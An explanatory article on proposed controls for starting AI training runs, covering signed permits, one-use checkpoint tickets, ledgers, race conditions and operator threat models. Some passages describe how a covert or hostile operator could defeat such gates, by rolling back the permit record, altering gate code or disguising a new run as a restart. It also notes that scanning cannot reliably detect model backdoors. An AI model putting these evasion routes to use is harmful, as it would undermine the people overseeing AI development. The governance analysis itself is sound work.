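# Pre-launch authorization of AI training runs: permits, one-use tickets and local ledgers

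## How a training run starts, and where permission can be required

Pre-launch authorization is a proposed control on AI development that would prevent a large training run from starting, or resuming from a saved state, until a check had found a valid permission and marked it as used. A training run is one continuous effort to produce a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, and it includes every restart. The issuer grants the permission and could be a regulator, a treaty body, or a safety team inside the company doing the training. The operator runs the machines and may be a different firm from the model's developer.

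The gate is a check that stops a job unless the operator presents either a permit, which is a signed permission for one described run, or a ticket, which allows a run to continue from one named saved state. Each permit or ticket can be used only once. The scheme also includes a ledger, a record that takes new entries and in which any later change to an old entry is detectable.

### The size of a run

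Training repeats one cycle, called a step, many times. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in training clusters, each step runs a batch of data forward through the model, works backward to compute gradients (the direction each weight should move to reduce the error), combines the gradients from all the chips, and updates the weights. A full run can occupy a cluster for months.

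The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second, the rating of a chip, corresponds to the car's speed. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. The forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter per token, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations, for a total of six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

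The developer chooses both numbers before launch, so an issuer can ask for the total in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for approval regulation modelled partly on aircraft certification, would require applicants to specify it "with precision". That is hard because there is no agreed standard for what to count, so a permit that states a FLOP figure also needs to define what the figure covers. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

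### From job request to training program

A launch begins when an engineer sends a request to a cluster's job scheduler. With Slurm, a common scheduler, the engineer submits a script and gets back a job number. SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, notes that the job may then wait in a queue for some time before the machines it needs are free. Li, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *BootSeer*, traced how jobs start at ByteDance, using a week of records from more than 28,000 jobs. The scheduler holds each job until enough chips are free and no higher-priority job is pending, then allocates machines. Every machine downloads the same software image, which is 25 to 40 gigabytes at ByteDance, installs whatever the image lacks and runs health checks. At several of these points, all the machines wait for the slowest. The training program starts only after these steps, with one process per chip.

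The program reads its configuration, which specifies the shape of the model, the batch size, where the data are, and whether to load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and training state). In the framework that NVIDIA's *bridge.training.setup* documents, the program next connects the processes to one another, builds the model and the optimizer (the routine that calculates how much to change each weight), loads any checkpoint, and finally sets up the data loader. The sample in PyTorch's *Train script* loads the checkpoint before it connects the processes, so a rule requiring permission "before initialization" would mean different things in the two programs.

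Li and colleagues timed the startup of a job with 11,520 GPUs. Launching the processes took 21 seconds, initializing the model 41 seconds, loading the checkpoint 3 minutes 13 seconds, and setting up the data loader 18.5 seconds. Verifying a signature would add negligible time to this, but waiting for a human signatory, or for an issuer's server that is down, would add a noticeable delay.

Some cluster software already checks jobs before they start. Kueue manages job queues on clusters that use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. According to Kueue's *Admission Check*, it reserves quota for a job, runs any outside checks the administrators have configured, and admits the job only if all of them pass. The examples in the documentation are about capacity, but an administrator could write a check that requires a permit. Kueue evicts a job if a check changes to "Rejected"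 after admission, so the same mechanism could enforce a revocation.

*Agora* (2026) describes a system for spreading one training run over many contributors' machines across the internet. Permission is required slightly later here, when each machine joins. A service called the Authorizer decides which machines may take part. It verifies that each one runs an unmodified build of the software, and machines must return to it during the run to refresh their credentials. The Authorizer is meant to protect the run from its participants, but a permit meant to protect other people from the run would work in much the same way.

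### Before data loading and before the first update

"Before training starts" can mean two points in the program. The first is before data loading, when the model is in the chips' memory, with random weights or weights from a checkpoint, but the program has not opened any data files. NVIDIA's framework already offers a hook at this point, partly for benchmark runs that must record their start before they touch real data. The chips may already be busy, since the documentation suggests using the hook to warm them up on mock data.

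Permission can also be required just before the first weight update, after the program has opened the files, fetched a batch, run it through the model and computed gradients. A gate here can examine the data that the loader delivered, whereas a gate before data loading has only the configuration's description of the data, unless it reads the files itself. The drawback of the later gate is that a refused run has already read the data. Refusal is then too late if the issuer is concerned about the data, for instance because they are confidential, but still in time if the concern is the model, because the weights have not changed.

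The time between the two places varies a good deal. Data loader setup took 18.5 seconds on ByteDance's large language job and more than five minutes on a smaller job that also trained on images.

### Saving, failing and starting again

Very large runs restart many times. *MoFa* (2025) recounts that Meta's run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Training programs therefore save checkpoints at intervals and resume from the latest good one after a failure.

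Training jobs also restart for reasons other than failure. Engineers go back to an older checkpoint when the model's error suddenly rises, and may restart from it several times while they look for the cause. Li and colleagues describe a job on 4,864 GPUs that went through 26 full startups, ten of them for debugging, in 21 hours. The job also had six "hot updates", which repeat only the environment and model setup. A gate at the scheduler would probably never detect those updates.

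Automatic restarts are a problem for a permission that works only once. When any worker process fails, PyTorch restarts all of them with the same program arguments. If the permit is among those arguments, the restart presents it a second time. Presenting a permission that has already been used is called a replay, and here it happens without anyone cheating. This is why there is a separate ticket for continuing a run.

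The same checkpoint file can be used to continue a training run or to start a new one, so the file alone doesn't show whether a job is new. NVIDIA's *Training Entry Points* describes one setting that restores the full training state and continues the run, and another that loads only the weights and begins a new run. An issuer has to decide which kind of permission each requires.

The control points, meaning the places in the life of a run where a gate can stand, come out as follows.

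| Control point | State of the run | What a gate there does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Admission by the scheduler | The job has a number and a place in the queue; no chip is working on it | What the program will do with the chips |
| Start of processes | The machines hold the software image | Settings the program reads afterwards |
| Before data loading | Model and optimizer are in memory; no data file is open | What the data loader will deliver |
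| Before the first update | The program has read data and computed gradients; the weights are unchanged | Changes to the run after its first step |
| Saving a checkpoint | New weights exist in memory | Where copies of the file go later |
| Loading a checkpoint | The job has its machines; the old weights are in storage | Other jobs that load another copy |

### Hashes and signatures

A permit has to refer to one particular configuration, data set or checkpoint, and it can do so by hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on training a small Tamil-first language model, describes monitoring that compared hashes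 of the data files during the run with those taken at launch. They matched at every check, which shows that the files had not changed but not that the program trained on them.

A description fixed at launch can quickly become outdated. Nineteen minutes into the same run, the team raised its spending cap to $5,000, which moved the machine's deadline to 155.5 hours of training.

A digital signature ties a hash to a signer. The issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature over the permit's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this permit. If the permit is edited, the check fails. *AIBoMGen* (2026) uses hashes and signatures at the end of a run. Its system produces a signed record of the training job, and an outsider can recompute the hash of the resulting file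 and compare it with the one on record.

However, a copy of a signed permit verifies as well as the original, even a year later, so cryptography alone cannot make a permit single-use. The system must also record which permits have been used. Because two jobs launched at the same moment could both find a permit unused, consuming a permit means marking it as used in the same indivisible step that lets the job proceed.

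### Who is being stopped

A gate's value depends on the operator. A cooperative operator wants to comply but may make mistakes, such as launching with last week's configuration file. A covert operator cheats only where it expects to get away with it. The term "covert" comes from cryptography, and Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, uses it for a company or government that might gain from breaking a training rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. A hostile operator controls the machines and will alter anything it can reach, including the gate.

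These types describe motive and conduct, not skill. Shavit's covert party may be a state with its own hackers, and the scheme is supposed to withstand them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, instead sorts adversaries by kind and resources into commercial, non-state and nation-state actors. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, since making it impossible is too high a standard. That is a sensible aim against a covert operator, who fears exposure, but it does much less against an operator who no longer cares about being caught.

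A gate's guarantees depend mostly on who holds the signing key, who runs the checking code, and where the record of used permissions is kept. An operator that holds the key can grant itself permission, and one that runs the checking code can change it. If the record is on the operator's own disks, the operator can restore an older copy in which a used permit still appears unused (a rollback). The gate can still catch a cooperative operator's mistakes when the operator controls all three. To stop a hostile operator, all three must be outside its control, and even then the gate covers only the machines behind it.

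### Why chips, and where the idea came from

Authorization schemes address concerns about AI models by controlling the computing power, or compute, used to train them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard reasons for focusing on compute. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. It is excludable, because whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, whereas published data and algorithms are easily copied. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. A concentrated supply chain helps with all three.

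The argument has weaknesses, some of which Sastry and colleagues point out. Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is computing. Compute is excludable, but the power to exclude lies first with whoever has the machines, which does not help when that party is the one to be stopped. Detectability may also be declining. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

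Proposals to make developers declare large runs beforehand were circulating by 2023. Shavit listed reporting duties and approval requirements among the rules that chip monitoring could support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 51 experts on 50 practices, including registration of large runs with a state actor. Majorities backed all but one of the 50. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in the magazine Asterisk, proposed that anyone with a large number of chips "preregister" each run. The developer, the data centre or both could file, and if both did, the filings could be checked against each other. The developer would declare what it meant to train, its safety measures, its previous model's evaluation results and the evaluations it planned next.

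Preregistration of this kind gives notice of a job but does not stop it. Several experts quoted in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) thought registration would help governments see what was coming, but some doubted it would reduce risk without enforcement powers. One worried about abuse of a "licence to compute", and another doubted that anybody could predict a model's dangers from a description of its training. That last objection applies equally to permits, and a better way of blocking unauthorized jobs would not resolve it.

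Multiparty control would go beyond notice by letting parties block a run. Sastry and colleagues described chips that would process a workload only after every required party had signed it cryptographically, and compared this to the permissive action links that keep one person from arming a nuclear weapon. They called it speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, partly because every party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress. Haydn Belfield, one of the paper's lead authors, included the idea in a plan for international institutions, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In an April 2026 review, Ansari still put multiparty control in the lowest of four feasibility classes. Ansari wrote, "No prototype exists," and left open how to manage the keys, what should happen when a signatory fails to respond, and how much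 the approvals would delay a launch.

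## A software permit that is spent before data is loaded

A gate in ordinary software needs no special chips and could run on any existing cluster. To see how one would work, take a developer that wants to train a language model with 70 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, using 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. At six operations per parameter per token, the run needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

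Assume that each chip can perform 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10¹² operations) and that the training program achieves 40% of this, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The cluster's speed is then

1,024 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1.56 million seconds, or 18 days. The run uses roughly 442,000 chip-hours. If each step processes 4 million tokens, the run has 375,000 steps of about four seconds each.

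At 30% efficiency the same run would take 24 days but still total 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a reason for a permit to limit operations rather than days.

No published system seems to require a training run to use up a permit before it starts, though a company may have built such a system for its own clusters. The gate described below is therefore an illustration. Its parts come from published designs, most of them made for other purposes, such as controlling what AI agents can acquire or deciding which hospitals can join a shared training session.

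### The fields of the permit

The issuer signs a short file with the following contents.

| Field | In the example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Run identity | The developer, the operator and a name for the run | Using the permit for another project |
| Code hash | Hash of the software image and the training program | Launching a different version of the program |
| Configuration hash | Hash of the file that sets 70 billion parameters, 375,000 steps and everything else | Launching with last week's file |
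| Data list hash | Hash of a list giving each data file's name, size and own hash | Adding, removing or swapping data files |
| FLOP ceiling | 6.6 × 10²³, about 5% above the plan | Training a larger model, or training for longer |
| Machines | Any 1,024 chips in one named cluster of 4,096 | Using the permit in another data centre |
| Expiry | Start within 14 days | Starting long after the issuer's reasons for approval have gone out of date |
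| Serial number | A number that the issuer never repeats | Starting two runs on one permit, provided the gate records the number |
| Signature | The issuer's signature over all the other fields | Forging a permit or editing a real one |

The permit includes a FLOP ceiling even though the configuration hash already fixes the size of the run, because an official who signs the hash cannot tell from it whether the model has 70 billion parameters or 700 billion. The ceiling shows the size in a form the official can read, and the gate can recompute it.

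The ceiling also needs a counting rule. Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and repeating the forward pass when they need them again. A full repeat raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for this run. An operator that counted every operation its chips performed would exceed the ceiling without having trained the model any further. The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on AI safety, propose keeping both a "ground truth" tally, based on all the computations that an output depends on, and good approximations to it. The six-operations rule is an approximation, but a gate can calculate it before the run begins.

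An extra space in the configuration file, or the same settings in a different order, would change the hash and make the permit invalid. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) avoids this by rewriting each request into one standard layout before hashing it. A training gate would need to do the same, or engineers would need a new permit whenever someone reformatted the file.

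The machines field names a whole cluster because chips break. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 1,024 chips would have about nine failures in 18 days, and a permit tied to particular chips would be useless after the first failure.

Anyone can copy a cluster's name, so the gate also needs a way to confirm that the job is running on that cluster. In *Agora*, the system for training across many contributors' machines, an Authorizer signs a credential containing a machine's public key, and the machine proves that it holds the matching private key by signing the opening messages of each connection. The gate could use the same method if the permit contained the cluster's public key. A stolen permit would then be useless on any other cluster, though the rightful holder could still present it twice.

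### Reserving, then consuming

The simplest gate would consume the permit at the first check, but many launches fail before training starts because a file is missing or a machine is faulty. With this gate, the ByteDance job with 26 full startups would have used up many permits while its engineers were still debugging.

A better arrangement reserves the permit before data loading and consumes it just before the first weight update. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar sequence for resources that an AI agent obtains during a task, such as cloud servers and credentials. The system sets aside the budget before contacting the provider, then quarantines whatever the provider returns and checks what it can do before activating it. The second check is needed because an agent with permission to buy a read-only server may receive one with administrator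 rights, even when every payment check passes.

The training gate has the same two stages. Before data loading, it

1. verifies the issuer's signature and the expiry date;
2. confirms that the job is running on the permitted cluster;
3. hashes the code, the configuration and the data list, and compares the results with the permit;
4. calculates the planned FLOP from the configuration and compares it with the ceiling;
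5. changes the permit's entry in the record from "unused" to "reserved by this job", and refuses the job if the entry was not "unused".

The program then opens its data files, fetches a batch and computes gradients. Before the first update, the gate

6. counts the parameters of the model in memory, and reads the batch size, the number of steps and the list of open data files from the running program;
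7. compares all of these with the approved configuration, data list and ceiling;
8. changes the entry from "reserved by this job" to "consumed", and waits until the record confirms that it has stored the change;
9. lets the first update go ahead.

Only one of the job's 1,024 processes accesses the record, and the rest wait for the result. If each process presented the permit separately, the first would succeed and the gate would reject the other 1,023.

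Steps 6 and 7 are there because a program can take settings from outside its configuration file. The file may specify 375,000 training steps while a command-line option raises that to 3.75 million, which would extend the run from 18 days to 180. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (2026), an individual's draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an adopted standard, applies the same idea to requests sent to AI models. Each permit contains a hash of the request that the issuer authorized. A later record contains a hash of the request that the system actually sent, and the hashes match only if the request is unchanged.

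A refusal at the second gate wastes only the startup time and about four seconds of computing. But the program has opened only its first files by then, so most of the data is still unexamined. The operator could hash all of it beforehand. At four bytes per token, the data takes up 6 terabytes, which storage that delivers 100 gigabytes per second could supply to the hashing program in a minute.

A reservation needs a time limit because the job holding it may die. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes. Job A reserves the permit and stalls for 40 minutes. Its reservation lapses, and job B reserves the permit before A recovers. When A then tries to consume the permit, step 8 fails because the entry now contains B's number.

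### Two jobs with one permit

Suppose an engineer accidentally submits the example run twice, and both jobs reach the first gate at almost the same moment. If checking the permit and marking it as used are separate operations, job A can read the record and find the permit unused, and job B can do the same a millisecond later, before A has marked it. Both jobs pass the check, mark the permit and proceed, so one permit has let through 1.26 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice what the issuer approved.

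The remedy is to combine the check and the mark in a single database instruction: set this entry to "reserved by job A" if it is "unused". A database can guarantee that it runs such instructions on any given entry one at a time. A's instruction runs first and changes the entry. B's instruction then fails because the entry is no longer "unused", and the gate stops job B.

Zhu and Wang get the same effect with a uniqueness rule. Using a permit adds a row to a table that cannot hold two rows for the same permit, so a second attempt causes a conflict and the database abandons the whole transaction. In tests, their reference version accepted all 20 legitimate sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The test nearest to launching a job used Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. Both legitimate cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones produced an unauthorized request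 to start a container. These results support the logic of single-use permits, but Zhu and Wang chose the cases themselves, and their proofs assume that nobody can compromise the program that does the checking.

The permit record and the chips are separate systems, so no database can eliminate the delay between storing "consumed" and making the first update. If the job crashes during that delay, the operator loses the permit without having trained anything. Reversing the order would be worse, because a crash could then leave a partly trained model and a permit that still appeared unused. It is better to lose the occasional permit and have the issuer replace it. If the job crashes later in the run, the operator needs a ticket to continue from a checkpoint.

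### When the record is unavailable

If the gate cannot reach the record, it cannot check whether a permit is unused. Letting jobs through would make every permit reusable until the outage ended, so the gate has to refuse them, which engineers call failing closed. IETF's *ORPRG Permit Receipts* (2026), another individual draft, defines failing closed as refusing whenever the evidence is missing, stale, ambiguous, replayed or otherwise impossible to verify.

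Failing closed can waste computing time, though fairly little in the example. An hour's outage at launch leaves 1,024 chips idle, wasting 1,024 chip-hours, while an unnoticed duplicate run would use 442,000. The loss is greater when machines are hard to get. *Agaram 2.5B* describes two lost chances to rent its eight-chip machine, one because of a bug in the launch script's own argument check and the other because the capacity had gone about two seconds after the software spotted it. A permit gate with a faulty check or a slow record could lose a launch in the same way. An operator would probably want to make most of the comparisons before requesting machines, and leave only the reservation and the final check for the launch itself.

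Keeping several copies of the record makes outages rarer, but simultaneous jobs become a problem again if two copies can each accept a reservation. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that handles this with Raft, a protocol in which a change takes effect only after a majority of the copies have stored it. If a network fault splits the copies into two groups, at most one group has a majority and can keep accepting changes.

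### A study that gated its own training

Some researchers already set conditions that must be met before their own training runs can start. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) is a preregistered study of how AI models learn to combine familiar parts in new ways. The researchers recorded hashes of 38 files, including all their code and the rules for judging the results, and deposited them with an outside archive before they drew the random seed for the experiment. They then archived a second document, which listed expected file hashes, test sizes and seeds, "before training was permitted".

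Each rented machine also had to pass four tests before its training counted. The first checked the hardware. The second compared the size and checksum of every downloaded file with the expected values. In the third, the machine repeated a short reference training run and had to reproduce the stored results bit for bit. The fourth tested the study's method of masking evidence.

The third test goes further than comparing hashes, since a machine with all the right files may still compute something different because of a faulty chip or driver. The researchers acknowledge that it covers only the segment that the machine repeats. The test also updates weights itself, so a permit scheme that used it would need an exception for test runs, and the issuer would have to say how long a test run can be.

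No step in this procedure used up a permit, and the researchers gave themselves permission. The procedure protected them against their own mistakes, and the outside archive let others detect later changes to the plan.

### Session admission in federated learning

In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Hospitals might do this with patient records they cannot legally pool. The institutions must agree on who may join a training session and what each participant may do. Fenoglio and Treleaven built a gateway that enforces such an agreement.

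An administrator at each institution issues signed tokens. A token contains the session's identifier, the institution, the holder, the holder's key, the permitted operations and an expiry date. The operations include fetching the current model, submitting an update and evaluating the result. The holder signs each request and sends it with the token. The gateway verifies the token, checks that it permits the requested operation, verifies the request signature and its timestamp, and records its decision with a reason.

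Fenoglio and Treleaven tried this on a small task, recognizing handwritten digits. They gave different participants different digits to stand in for restricted medical data. The gateway accepted valid requests, and training proceeded. It refused an evaluation request from a participant whose token did not cover evaluation, and it refused requests whose signature was out of date or came from the wrong key. Over 1,000 requests, a full check took a median of 0.261 milliseconds.

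That figure excludes the time needed to write the decision to disk. A gate that consumes permits adds that time, because it has to wait until the change is saved in the record. Even so, a delay many thousands of times longer than the figure would hardly matter in an 18-day run.

The more important difference is that the tokens are reusable by design. A holder can make any number of requests until the token expires, as long as each request has a fresh signature. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026), a companion paper by the same two authors, sets out the wider architecture. It argues that institutions with no common authority need permissions that each can verify locally, without consulting a shared service. Their prototype starts a training session when it receives a valid signed token. Single-use permits lose this independence because the gate must consult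 the record of used permits.

The gateway is designed for "honest-but-fallible" settings, where the usual problems are configuration errors and gaps in the audit trail. It does not address stolen keys or permissions withdrawn during a session. Within those limits, it is good evidence that signed permissions can control a training job with negligible overhead.

Agora's Authorizer has done a comparable job on a much larger run. For 40 days, it controlled which machines could join the training of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. By the six-operations rule, that run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/24 of the compute in the example. The Authorizer's credentials are also reusable, but the operator can remove a machine by not renewing them.

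### Checking what goes into a run

A permit identifies the files that a run will use but does not show that they are safe. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a separate gate that inspects every model, data set and software package a team wants to bring into the training environment from outside.

Each item should arrive with signed claims about how its makers produced it. For a model, these cover the data, the code, the software environment, the main training settings, the type of chip, and the run's start and end times. A hash ties the claims to the exact file, so nobody can attach them to a different one. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the file for malicious code, then allows, blocks or quarantines it.

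Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a partly trained model from a public site to fine-tune it. Nobody has signed the model, and its file format allows hidden code to run as soon as a program loads the file. The gate quarantines the model and reports which claims are missing and how to fix the problem. If the organization has a sandbox, it can load the file there. If this led to an unexpected attempt to contact the network, the gate would block the model instead of quarantining it.

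The claims largely overlap with the permit's fields, but they describe a finished run, while a permit describes a future one. The two gates would work well together, but their order matters because a file that can run code when loaded has to pass inspection before the training program loads it. Quarantine would also be useful at the permit gate. If the only mismatch is a newer graphics driver, it makes sense to hold the job and ask a person.

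The proposal is a position paper and reports no results so far. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious files and models with hidden backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. They accept that scanning cannot reliably find a backdoor in a model's behaviour, and that many items in circulation have no signed claims. A strict gate might therefore quarantine a lot of harmless material.

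### Withholding the key to the data

All of the gates described so far return yes or no, and they work only if the training program stops when the result is no. Google's system is stronger because the program cannot function without something the gate holds.

The system trains language models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, on text from users' phones. Each phone encrypts its data before uploading it and attaches a policy listing the only programs allowed to process it. The policy, which Google publishes in a public log, contains the full text of the training program and hashes of the software that runs it. A key service releases the decryption keys only to machines that can use their processors to prove they are running exactly this software.

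*Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), an earlier description of the design, calls the key service a "ledger", although its main job is to make decisions. The paper describes it as a store of keys combined with a policy engine that keeps a record of earlier events. The service handles only keys, not the data, so its workload does not grow with the size of the data set.

Two other features have close parallels in the training permit. In the sample policy that Daly and colleagues print, the approved program includes a ceiling on how much the finished model may reveal about any one user, and it halts with an error if the planned run would exceed that ceiling. A FLOP ceiling could work the same way, as a line in a program the issuer has approved. The keys also expire. If they last 30 days and collecting the data takes six, training has 24 days to produce results. Key expiry is a firmer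 limit than a date the program is supposed to check, although the key service enforces it only on a "best-effort" basis.

The operator can still supply settings while the program is running, and these do not appear in the public log. Outsiders have to read the approved program to see what such settings could change. Likewise, for a training permit, either the issuer's hash must cover every setting or the approved program must keep the remaining ones within safe bounds.

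Google has used the system in production to train an English model in three weeks, compared with two months for the previous one. Typing speed held steady in a trial with 3.5 million devices in each arm. Training was faster because the computation moved from phones to servers, so the speedup is little evidence of how much overhead the gate adds. The largest models so far have had 10 million parameters, one seven-thousandth of the 70 billion in the example. The experiments used as few as 14 machines, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models would need GPUs inside the protected environment and faster communication between machines.

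This method also faces a more basic obstacle with large language models, because a company that trains on text from the web already has its data, and an outside issuer would have no key to withhold. The phones' owners can withhold a key because Google does not otherwise have their data in readable form.

### Who administers the gate

The software gate works well for a cooperative operator. It stops a test script that picks up the full-size configuration by accident, since nobody has issued a permit for that job. It stops the second of two identical submissions. It also catches a typo of 15 trillion tokens for 1.5 trillion, which might otherwise go unnoticed until the run failed to finish on time. It does not catch mistakes in the permit itself. If the issuer signs a configuration with the wrong learning rate, the gate will admit the job and the run will go badly.

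An operator is usually an organization whose members have different levels of access to the cluster. The gate is a real barrier to engineers who can submit jobs but cannot change the cluster's software. A safety team that issues permits could use the gate to enforce its decisions within the company, provided that the cluster's administrators cooperate.

The guarantee against a covert operator is much weaker, because a check that runs entirely on the operator's own machines exposes nothing to outsiders. Deterrence would have to come from something else, such as a ledger that outsiders can examine or independent evidence of what the chips were doing.

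The gate runs on machines that the operator administers, so a hostile operator can change it at will. Keeping the signing key and the record on the issuer's own servers would not prevent this, because software on the operator's machines would still control whether the first update proceeds, and the run needs nothing that the issuer holds.

Operators also use the same power for ordinary, honest administration. Agora's operators can change the admission rules, including hardware requirements and capacity limits, during a run without restarting the service. An operator can easily adjust limits it sets for itself, such as the Agaram team's spending cap. This is convenient when the first guess was wrong, but it also means that such limits offer little assurance to anyone else.

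In *AIBoMGen*, by contrast, engineers submit a model, a data set and training settings through a secure interface, and the platform runs the training itself, so the people who request a run do not administer the machines that perform it. The platform currently handles only classification and regression tasks on tables and images.

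## One-use tickets for continuing from a checkpoint

The gate consumes a launch permit just before the first weight update, after which the permit has no effect. This is a serious weakness because large runs stop and restart many times. If the gate admitted every restart, an operator could start a new job by labelling it a restart, but refusing every restart would end most large runs within days. Anyone who can read a checkpoint can also copy it and continue training on other machines.

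Training teams routinely copy checkpoints. During the run that *Agaram 2.5B* describes, a program on another machine fetched the newest checkpoint about every two hours. Each copy was about 33 GB and took 30 to 70 minutes. The team kept the copies as backups and evaluated some of them while training continued. A ban on copying would put honest runs at risk, so a ticket restricts who may continue training from a checkpoint.

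### How often a run restarts

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two Meta clusters, covering 4 million jobs on NVIDIA A100 chips. It reports a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for jobs with 1,024 GPUs. At that rate, the 18-day (432-hour) example run would restart 432 / 7.9 ≈ 55 times.

That is probably too many, because the 7.9-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Kokolis and colleagues also model the mean time to failure as 1 / (N × r), where N is the number of machines and r is the number of failures per machine per day. On the larger cluster, r was 0.0065. With eight chips to a machine, the example run needs 128 machines, which gives

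1 / (128 × 0.0065) ≈ 1.2 days ≈ 29 hours,

or about 15 restarts. The paper also puts the mean time to failure at around 10 hours for jobs of about 4,000 GPUs, and those should fail more often than jobs a quarter of the size.

Figures from newer chips are even lower. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, there would be about nine restarts. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports more than 100 recoveries in a several-week ByteDance run on over 10,000 GPUs, which scales down to roughly ten for 1,024 chips.

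The failure rate also changes over time. On Meta's larger cluster, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand machine-days, or 6 to 40 restarts for the example run. Meta's clusters also limit every job to seven days, so an 18-day run would need three jobs even if nothing failed.

A ticket scheme should therefore be able to handle 55 restarts, even if 15 is a better guess. It also has to handle crash loops, in which a job keeps failing and rejoining the queue. One 1,024-GPU job at Meta did this 35 times, so a single fault would have used up 35 tickets if each restart required one.

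### What a ticket contains

The issuer signs a short file that contains

- the run's identity and the serial number of its launch permit;
- the hash of one checkpoint;
- a FLOP allowance;
- the hash of the previous ticket;
- the cluster where the ticket is valid, an expiry date and a serial number.

The checkpoint hash has to cover everything that affects how training continues. If the ticket covered only the weights, an operator could resume with a different optimizer state or from a different place in the data. *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, records the weights, the optimizer's state and the state of the random alterations made to the data. It combines the hashes of an epoch's checkpoints in a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes groups of hashes together until one remains. The same method would work for a large checkpoint saved as many files, with each file hashed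 separately first.

At Agaram's ratio of file size to parameters, a checkpoint of the example model would be about 920 GB. Storage that delivers 100 GB per second could send it to the hashing program in about nine seconds.

A hash identifies a file, though, and the same model can be stored in different files. The Agaram team converted checkpoints to another format for evaluation. For the one checkpoint they compared, the converted model picked the same top token as the original at every position, but its file would have had a different hash. An engineer who converts a checkpoint would need a new ticket to continue from the converted copy, and a search for known hashes would miss that copy.

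Each ticket refers to the previous one, forming a chain back to the permit. Ticket 1 comes with the permit and points to it, since there is no checkpoint yet. Ticket 2 names the checkpoint saved at the end of ticket 1, and so on. If the engineers want to go back to an older checkpoint, the issuer signs a new ticket for it. Two tickets then have the same predecessor, so anyone reading the chain can see that the run has branched.

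### Twenty tickets and their restarts

Dividing the example run into 20 tickets gives each an allowance of

6.3 × 10²³ / 20 = 3.15 × 10²² FLOP.

At the cluster's speed of 4.05 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, one ticket lasts about 77,800 seconds, or 21.6 hours, and covers 18,750 steps.

A job that crashes within those 21.6 hours doesn't need a new ticket. The gate consumes the ticket once, and the record then keeps an entry with the compute used so far, the hash of the latest checkpoint and an attempt number. After a crash, the new job presents the same ticket. The gate checks that the job is loading the latest recorded checkpoint, raises the attempt number by one in an indivisible step, and lets the job use the remaining allowance. If the old job lost its connection but is still running, its attempt number is now out of date, and the gate sends it a stop command when it next reports progress.

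Each crash also forces the run to repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues find that large jobs typically save a checkpoint every hour, so a crash loses half an hour of training on average. With 55 crashes, the example run would repeat 27.5 hours of work, or 4.0 × 10²² FLOP. This would exceed the permit's ceiling of 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is only 3 × 10²² above the plan. With 15 crashes, the repeated work would be 1.1 × 10²² FLOP, which fits. Saving every 15 minutes would reduce the repeated work to 1.0 × 10²² FLOP even with 55 crashes.

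It seems better for the issuer to count all the work and let the operator draw an extra ticket from the margin than to count only steps that advance the run. Counting only those steps would avoid the problem, but an operator could then train the same stretch several times on different data and keep the best result without using any more of its allowance.

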